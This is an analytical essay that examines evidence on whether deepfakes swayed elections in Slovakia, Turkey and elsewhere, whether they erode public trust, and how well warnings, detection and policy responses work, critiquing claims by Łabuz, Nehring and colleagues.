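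De Nadal and Jančárik explain Fico's victory mainly by other causes. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media profiles had been active since at least 2010. The previous government had collapsed in December 2022 after long infighting, and before the election only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government. Almost four in five regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother, and many had tired of supporting Ukraine. These conditions make the win by Fico's party, Smer, unsurprising even without a deepfake, but they don't rule out an additional effect from the clip. De Nadal and Jančárik do not estimate how many votes any of these causes won for Smer.

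Łabuz and Nehring do not side with those who dismiss deepfakes either. They doubt that Simon, Altay and Mercier's point about reliance on mainstream news applies to Slovakia. Slovaks have very little trust in the news, which tends to lead people to other sources, and well-known politicians shared the clip. More than half the population already believed stories about election manipulation.

That last fact made the recording believable, but it probably also limited the effect on the liberal vote, because the people readiest to believe that liberals would rig an election were mostly not going to vote for them. Tódová told The Times that her friends and readers recognised the fake, while supporters of Smer and Republika thought it was real. But friends also wrote to her about university-educated colleagues who believed it. The recording is more likely to have mobilised some voters on Fico's side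 than to have driven many away from the liberals, but nobody has shown that it did either.

### Was there a deepfake in Turkey?

İnce had lost to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in 2018 and was running again in 2023 for his own small party. The Guardian's *Turkish presidential candidate quits race after release of alleged sex tape* (2023) reports that he called the alleged sex tape a deepfake that used footage from "an Israeli porn site". Łabuz and Nehring accept his account, refer to "deep porn" and call his withdrawal a clear confirmation that the strategy works.

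Łabuz and Nehring cite the same Guardian article for the episode, as do Gehringer and colleagues. It includes İnce's denial but no forensic finding. A denial is not enough to establish how a video was made, as the Thiagarajan recordings in India showed. İnce may also have been right that the tape did not show him even if no AI was involved, since someone could have put a false caption on footage of another man.

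The Turkish fact-checking organisation Teyit examined this campaign closely in *The State of Information Disorder* (2023). The section on İnce's exit describes a forged receipt for a payment of 10 million lira to him from a member of Erdoğan's party, and four fake accounts that announced resignations from İnce's party on a single day. It does not mention the sex tape, so it does not support calling the tape a deepfake. The omission is not evidence that the tape was genuine either, because Teyit examines only claims that it can check against open sources.

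Teyit generally found cheapfakes during the campaign rather than deepfake videos. The most prominent was a clip that Erdoğan played at a rally in Istanbul on 7 May. Someone had edited a campaign video of the main opposition candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, to include footage of Murat Karayılan, a senior member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Turkey treats as terrorist. The edit suggested that the PKK was backing Kılıçdaroğlu. Teyit published a correction within hours. Two weeks later Erdoğan brought the footage up again on television, saying "whether the video is edited or not".

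Łabuz and Nehring argue that the rally clip, even if it was a cheapfake made with ordinary editing, very likely imitated a deepfake pattern of disinformation. That seems backwards, because people were splicing together misleading films long before deepfakes existed. If the clip was a cheapfake and the origin of the sex tape is unknown, neither of their two main Turkish examples is a confirmed deepfake.

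### What İnce's withdrawal changed

Whether or not the tape was a deepfake, it may have helped push İnce out of the presidential election, and Łabuz and Nehring are right that this is a different kind of harm from costing him some votes. But İnce had other reasons to leave. According to The Guardian, his support had peaked at about 10% and had fallen to almost 2% in some polls; Łabuz and Nehring put it at 5%. Teyit records that many people had been urging him to step aside. When he announced his withdrawal, he spoke of failing to offer Turkey a third way.

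In the first round on 14 May, Erdoğan won 49.5% of the vote, Kılıçdaroğlu 44.9% and a third candidate, Sinan Oğan, 5.2%. İnce's name was still on the ballot and drew about 0.4%, but he had already withdrawn, so this doesn't show which estimate of his earlier support was right. A candidate needed more than half the votes to win outright. If İnce had stayed and taken 2% or 5%, neither Erdoğan nor Kılıçdaroğlu would have reached that threshold. The same two men would almost certainly have met in the second round, which Erdoğan won by about 52% to 48%. The withdrawal could have affected the outcome only indirectly, for instance by changing the mood between the rounds.

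The effect of a smear is also distinct from the effect of using AI to make it. If the tape did drive İnce out, AI's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if his enemies had used a lookalike, a mislabelled film or a rumour. Sexual smears worked well enough before deepfakes for that difference to be quite small. AI probably contributed more in Slovakia, because familiar voices made an unlikely conversation sound real to some listeners, although the chain emails also included a transcript with the same accusation.

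### Three descriptions of the same effect

The strength of Łabuz and Nehring's claim varies. In one passage they "assume some non-key impact" on results in two countries. In their conclusions they write that it is "safe to assume" that the deepfakes in Slovakia and Turkey had "some effect". A month later, in a follow-up paper with Gehringer, they wrote of a "measurable effect on the election itself".

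The last version is wrong because Gehringer and colleagues report no measurement. In the same passage, they say the real impact is difficult to measure without a suitable method. "Safe to assume" is also too strong. The evidence is consistent with a small effect of unknown size in Slovakia and, in Turkey, with an effect from a smear that may not have involved AI.

### Attacks just before a vote

The attacks in Slovakia and Turkey both came in the last days of a campaign, when there was little time to respond. In 2019, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron had warned that a falsehood spread at a "decisional checkpoint", a short period before an irrevocable decision, can do damage that no later correction will undo. Łabuz and Nehring expect others to copy the strategy, and their warning holds however large the effects were in these two cases.

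Waiting until the last moment also has a drawback for an attacker, since the fake has less time to spread. The Slovak clip still spread quickly because it was shared by politicians who had large followings and were not careful about what they shared. Hargaš told IPI that the damage takes a few hours and the reaction takes days, but in this case Denník N published its denial less than four hours after Harabin's post, and AFP published its full analysis less than ten hours after it. It was harder to get a correction to the people who had heard the clip, particularly in private groups and by email.

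Gehringer and colleagues pointed to the same timing in two of the cases from early 2024, the recordings meant to keep Imran Khan's supporters at home and the Bangladeshi withdrawal video. They thought the New Hampshire calls probably had a manageable influence on the outcome, although an investigation of their reach was still under way in May 2024.

The Bangladeshi video fits Chesney and Citron's idea best. A supporter who believed it and voted for somebody else could not take the vote back, even if they learned the truth the next morning.

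## Do deepfakes erode trust, and what do the authors advise?

Łabuz and Nehring worry less about one well-timed fake than about "a dozen or so deep fakes of mediocre quality" on minor issues. Their argument, which they spread over several passages, runs like this:

1. Many deepfakes appear, most of them unconvincing.
2. People become unsure which recordings are real.
3. They start to doubt genuine recordings, and politicians can exploit the doubt.
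4. They lose trust in candidates, parties and elections, and some of them stop voting.

Deepfakes could erode trust even if no single fake fools anyone, so the finding that no deepfake decided an election in 2023 doesn't rule this out. The claim that they do erode trust needs separate evidence, which is uneven.

### Are people becoming less sure?

Łabuz and Nehring's evidence of growing uncertainty comes mainly from two 2023 surveys. One was by Luminate, a philanthropic foundation that funds work on technology and democracy. More than 70% of its British and German respondents who understood AI and deepfakes were concerned about the threat to elections. The other was an American survey by Home Security Heroes, a website about home security and identity theft. In that survey, 77% said they had come across deepfakes of political candidates, 74.7% were concerned about the effect on the 2024 election,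 and over 40% reported scepticism or a sense of having been misled.

Someone can be concerned that deepfakes will fool other people and still trust the news. The 77% is also hard to interpret, because respondents could not report fakes they had taken for real and may have counted cheapfakes. Łabuz and Nehring cite the two surveys for a "noticeable correlation" between the rising number of deepfakes and low trust in the media, but to show one they would have needed figures from several points in time, or from places with more and fewer deepfakes. Gehringer and colleagues later gave the 70% as a share of all respondents, although it applied only to those who understood the technology.

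Łabuz and Nehring also cite Ahmed (2023), who found a correlation between seeing deepfakes and scepticism about news on social media. Either could cause the other, since sceptical people may be quicker to decide that a video is fake. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) criticise several of Ahmed's surveys on the sharing of deepfakes for relying on respondents' own idea of what a deepfake is. Reports of having seen a deepfake have the same weakness.

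### Genuine recordings taken for fakes

The evidence that people dismiss real recordings is stronger. In October 2023 the Israeli government published a photograph of children killed in the Hamas attack. Online users called it a deepfake and cited detection software as proof, but the photograph was genuine. Commenters also dismissed many real images of the war in Gaza.

Gehringer and colleagues add a German case, in which far-right politicians and their supporters falsely claimed that pictures of mass demonstrations against racism were AI-generated to exaggerate the crowds. They also mention a Tesla lawyer who suggested in a Los Angeles court in 2023 that a statement attributed to Elon Musk might be a deepfake.

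These cases show that people do make the accusation. They don't show that AI has made people more doubtful overall, because partisans in a war have always had reasons to reject the other side's pictures. In the Israeli case, AI added a plausible explanation for how someone could have faked the photograph, and a software tool that seemed to confirm that it was fake.

Łabuz and Nehring also mention that the American broadcaster CBS rejected about 900 videos that supposedly showed events in Gaza. They do not say how many of these were deepfakes, and CBS would have had to reject old or mislabelled footage as well. They reasonably treat the episode as a sign that newsrooms can still keep fakes out, though doing so takes resources.

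The example from Gabon is weaker than Łabuz and Nehring make it sound. They write that the military launched a coup in late 2018 because of rumours that a video of President Ali Bongo was a deepfake and that he was dead. The attempt took place in January 2019 and failed. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* reports that the situation was already precarious, that the plotters cited the video as part of their motivation, and that forensic analysis later found no sign of manipulation. Gehringer and colleagues give the right year but write that the rumour "was enough to trigger" the coup, which is more than anyone can know about the soldiers' motives.

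### From distrust to staying at home

Łabuz and Nehring assert that accumulated distrust demobilises voters, but they offer no turnout figures and no survey of people who stayed at home. Their closest evidence comes from Bulgaria, where they compare the polls with the results and guess by elimination that the fake video of Prime Minister Denkov, if it had any effect, discouraged people from voting. In Slovakia, where they think the fake recording was meant to demobilise liberal voters, turnout went up.

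Other researchers have not filled the gap. Ching and colleagues searched for studies published up to April 2024 on how viewing deepfakes affects beliefs, memories and behaviour. They found 22, none of which examined voting choice or followed participants over a longer period. Almost all studies in this field measure reactions immediately after one viewing, so they would miss a cumulative effect. The claim about voters could be true, but it is still a hypothesis.

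### Pollution or apocalypse?

Łabuz and Nehring propose replacing "information apocalypse" with "pollution of the information environment". They cite Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who had said that deepfakes "pollute the public information ecosystem". They object that the older term has no testable threshold, and that predicting an apocalypse may help bring it about if people who keep hearing that they can trust nothing start to reject genuine recordings.

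Fallis wrote that as deepfakes become more prevalent, it may be irresponsible simply to believe what a video shows. Łabuz and Nehring reply that for now it is irresponsible simply *not* to believe it. The two positions are compatible, since Fallis was describing a future in which fakes are common, and Łabuz and Nehring found mostly isolated cases.

Łabuz and Nehring also never say how many fakes or how much doubt would count as "pollution", or when it would turn into the "over-pollution" that they think could end in an apocalypse after all. As they use the word, a single deepfake seems to be enough, so nothing they found in the 2023 campaigns could have shown that the environment was clean.

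The lack of a threshold is less damaging for "pollution" than it would be for "apocalypse", because pollution comes in degrees and the term can do without a threshold if there is a way to measure the amount. Researchers could, for example, track the share of genuine recordings that people reject as fake from year to year. Łabuz and Nehring write that the reduced value of recordings "can be empirically measured", but they don't measure it. In preferring the milder word, they also assume that it will leave readers calmer, but they don't test this.

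In *Personalising fakes*, Nehring (2025) still concludes that the apocalypse "has yet to materialize". But Nehring now uses "over pollution" to mean a flood of AI-generated material of every kind, and mentions pessimistic scenarios in which AI would generate 90% of online content in 2026. That share is easier to define than a level of doubt, but it is a poor measure of deception because it includes machine-written product descriptions as well as forged confessions. The essay is also inconsistent about elections. Nehring writes that the Slovak and Turkish deepfakes had a "decisive influence", then concludes that AI disinformation has decisively influenced no election. This is probably loose wording rather than a change of view, since Nehring adds in both passages that the fakes did not change the results.

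### Do warnings lower trust?

The worry about a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on Łabuz and Nehring's claim that "it was already proved" that regularly repeated warnings reduce trust, cause excessive scepticism and lead people to label real material as fake more often. Neither of the two studies they cite proves this.

In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, Vaccari and Chadwick summarise their experiment for general readers. They showed each of 2,005 British adults one of three versions of the demonstration video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. Two were short clips that did not reveal the fakery. The third was the full video, which shows the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice and warning viewers about deepfakes. Participants then said whether they thought Obama had ever used the insult.

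About 16% believed that he had, with no significant difference between the versions. Of those who saw the short clips, 35% and 37% said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure also reported slightly less trust in news on social media. By making more people unsure, the deceptive clips lowered trust by a tiny amount, about 0.015 points on a four-point scale.

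The version with a warning therefore left people less uncertain than the versions without one, which is almost the opposite of what Łabuz and Nehring cite the experiment to show. Participants saw only one video, so the experiment did not test repetition. Every group saw a deepfake, so it also can't show how a warning compares with saying nothing.

Vaccari and Chadwick describe a spiral similar to Łabuz and Nehring's, in which uncertainty leads to distrust and then to cynicism, but they present it as a likely outcome and tested only its beginning. Even the headline about "all news media" is too broad, since Vaccari and Chadwick asked only about news on social media. Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, complained that the *Washington Post* had changed the headline of their summary just before publication and that the new headline "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

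In the other study, *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) classified 1,231 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 about deepfakes in the war in Ukraine. Sixty tweets called real media fake, while only 11 correctly identified a deepfake. Many of the false accusations concerned a video in which Vladimir Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone, an effect of the video's processing. In 85 tweets, fear of deepfakes had undermined the writer's trust in footage of the war.

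This is useful evidence that people make such accusations without any politician prompting them. But Twomey and colleagues collected only tweets that contained the word "deepfake", so they cannot say how common the attitude was. They did not measure anyone's trust before and after a warning, and they accept that some of the people tweeting may already have held conspiratorial beliefs. They raise the possibility that news coverage is "creating more distrust", although their abstract states this more strongly.

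Łabuz and Nehring could have found better support elsewhere. Twomey and colleagues mention an experiment in which training helped people to spot deepfakes but reduced their ability to identify real media correctly by 9%. The most careful test came later, in Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a secretly filmed conversation in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others saw a deepfake. Beforehand, some read a generic reminder that deepfakes exist, some read a specific statement that this video was a deepfake, and the rest read no warning. The table gives the share who judged the official guilty because of what the video showed.

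| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Generic | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In a comparison group, who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, the figure was 10.4%.

The generic warning made people significantly less sure of the official's guilt even when the video was real, although it did not make them significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic warnings. This supports Łabuz and Nehring's concern, though each group had only 34 to 48 people, the official was fictional, and everyone read at most one warning. The effect of repeated warnings on trust over months remains untested.

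Specific warnings worked better against the deepfake, but were far from fully effective. Among people who had read either warning and agreed that the video was fake, 45% still relied on it to find the official guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule out that some of them were just following the story, as they would a film. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study with similar results. Deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

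### Homemade deepfakes against plain text

Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, tested whether deepfakes damage politicians more than ordinary written lies do. They asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with tools available online. They then presented invented scandals about two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, to 443 people as text, synthetic audio or video.

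*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered the invented event after reading about it, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a better video made with a paid service. It also reports that the paid video reduced willingness to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio by 31%, but that the fakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues themselves put the largest fall at 20% and conclude that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. In a follow-up with 300 people, they found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after telling participants the truth.

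Other comparisons had roughly similar results. Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* found deepfake videos about as credible as false text or audio. Ching and colleagues found only six studies that made such a comparison, and the results conflicted. In two, people rated deepfakes as more vivid and credible, while the other four found no advantage.

More than three quarters of the Irish participants correctly identified the invented stories, but 33% also called a true story fake. Deepfakes may not have caused this distrust, because the participants had just been asked whether any of the stories were false, which would make most people look for one.

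### How large is the liar's dividend?

The Thiagarajan recordings in India showed how a politician might dismiss an awkward recording as fabricated. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether doing so helps the politician. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal involving one of four politicians, two from each party. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed political opponents.

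When participants had read about the scandal as text, both versions raised support, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with when the politician said nothing, a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed.

When participants had seen the scandal on video, the denial failed in three of four tests. It worked only in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, in the version that blamed opponents. This is some evidence against the trust argument, because deepfakes ought to encourage the form of the liar's dividend that relies on doubt about recordings. At the time of the experiments, video was still strong enough evidence to withstand most of these denials. AI video has since become much cheaper and more familiar, so the result may no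 longer hold. Schiff and colleagues also did not test audio, which is what Thiagarajan disputed.

Schiff and colleagues had expected false claims of fakery to lower trust in the media generally, but found no significant effect compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after such claims than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. Claiming "misinformation" also didn't win significantly more support than a plain denial. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so part of the liar's dividend may have nothing to do with AI. The study leaves open whether hearing such claims repeatedly would do more harm.

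### The advice

Łabuz and Nehring end with fairly modest recommendations. Journalists should report on deepfakes without apocalyptic language, and researchers and teachers of media literacy should pay more attention to how people react to fakes than to the technology. Gehringer and colleagues go much further. They recommend that:

- public institutions prepare response strategies and report regularly on the fakes and false narratives in circulation;
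- parties and media organisations agree on a code of conduct for AI in campaigns;
- schools, officials, candidates, journalists and influencers receive training in media and AI literacy;
- "deep fake response units" deal with fakes that appear just before a vote;
- governments and companies improve detection tools and make them more widely available;
- authorities vigorously enforce the EU's AI Act and the platforms' own rules;
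- researchers build a framework for measuring what deepfakes do.

This longer list does not include the call for calmer journalism. Gehringer and colleagues also write that it is "only a matter of time" before the influence of deepfakes on elections increases, the sort of forecast that Łabuz and Nehring had criticised a month earlier. Regular public reports on deepfakes also conflict with Łabuz and Nehring's belief that repeated warnings reduce trust, because such reports are themselves repeated warnings.

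Clark and Lewandowsky found that a warning about a particular fake reduces its influence, whereas a general reminder that fakes exist also reduces the influence of genuine evidence. Institutions could therefore partly protect trust by publishing what they know about identified fakes and avoiding campaigns that tell people to suspect everything. There is a modest precedent in Ukraine, where the government warned that Russia might release a deepfake of President Zelensky surrendering. When one appeared on a hacked news site in March 2022, Zelensky quickly rebutted it and many people on Twitter said they had expected it. The video was also very poor, so the warning can't fully explain why it failed.

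This approach works only if the identification is correct. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, falsely labelling the real video as fake reduced belief in it from 89.7% to 65.8%, an effect that would help a politician with something to hide. Detection software can produce such false labels, as it did with the Israeli photograph, and the forensic teams in the Thiagarajan case disagreed about the shorter clip. Wider access to detectors could therefore increase false accusations unless the tools come with accurately reported error rates and someone competent to interpret them.

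The problem that response units address varies from case to case. In Slovakia the first corrections appeared within hours, but it was hard to get them to the people who had heard the clip. In Germany the response was too slow. Activists published a deepfake in late 2023 of Chancellor Olaf Scholz calling for a ban on the far-right AfD, and large platforms left it up until a court ordered its removal three months later. A unit with good contacts at the platforms might have helped there, but it would do little about private messages and chain emails.

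Under the AI Act's timetable, people and organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes have had to disclose that the content is artificial since 2 August 2026. Enforcement should work best against parties and advertisers, who can be identified and located, and worst against anonymous forgers. Gehringer and colleagues doubt the value of labels, writing that they do not stop people from sharing or believing fakes. This is too pessimistic about belief, because the specific warning nearly halved the share of people who relied on the deepfake. They may be right about sharing, since Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which AI labels reduced belief but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the content.

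The recommendation to measure impact matters most for the trust argument, but Gehringer and colleagues do not say what the framework would contain. To test the argument, researchers could survey the same people several times during a campaign, each time asking them to judge a mix of genuine and fake recordings, and then check whether those who had grown more doubtful were less likely to vote.
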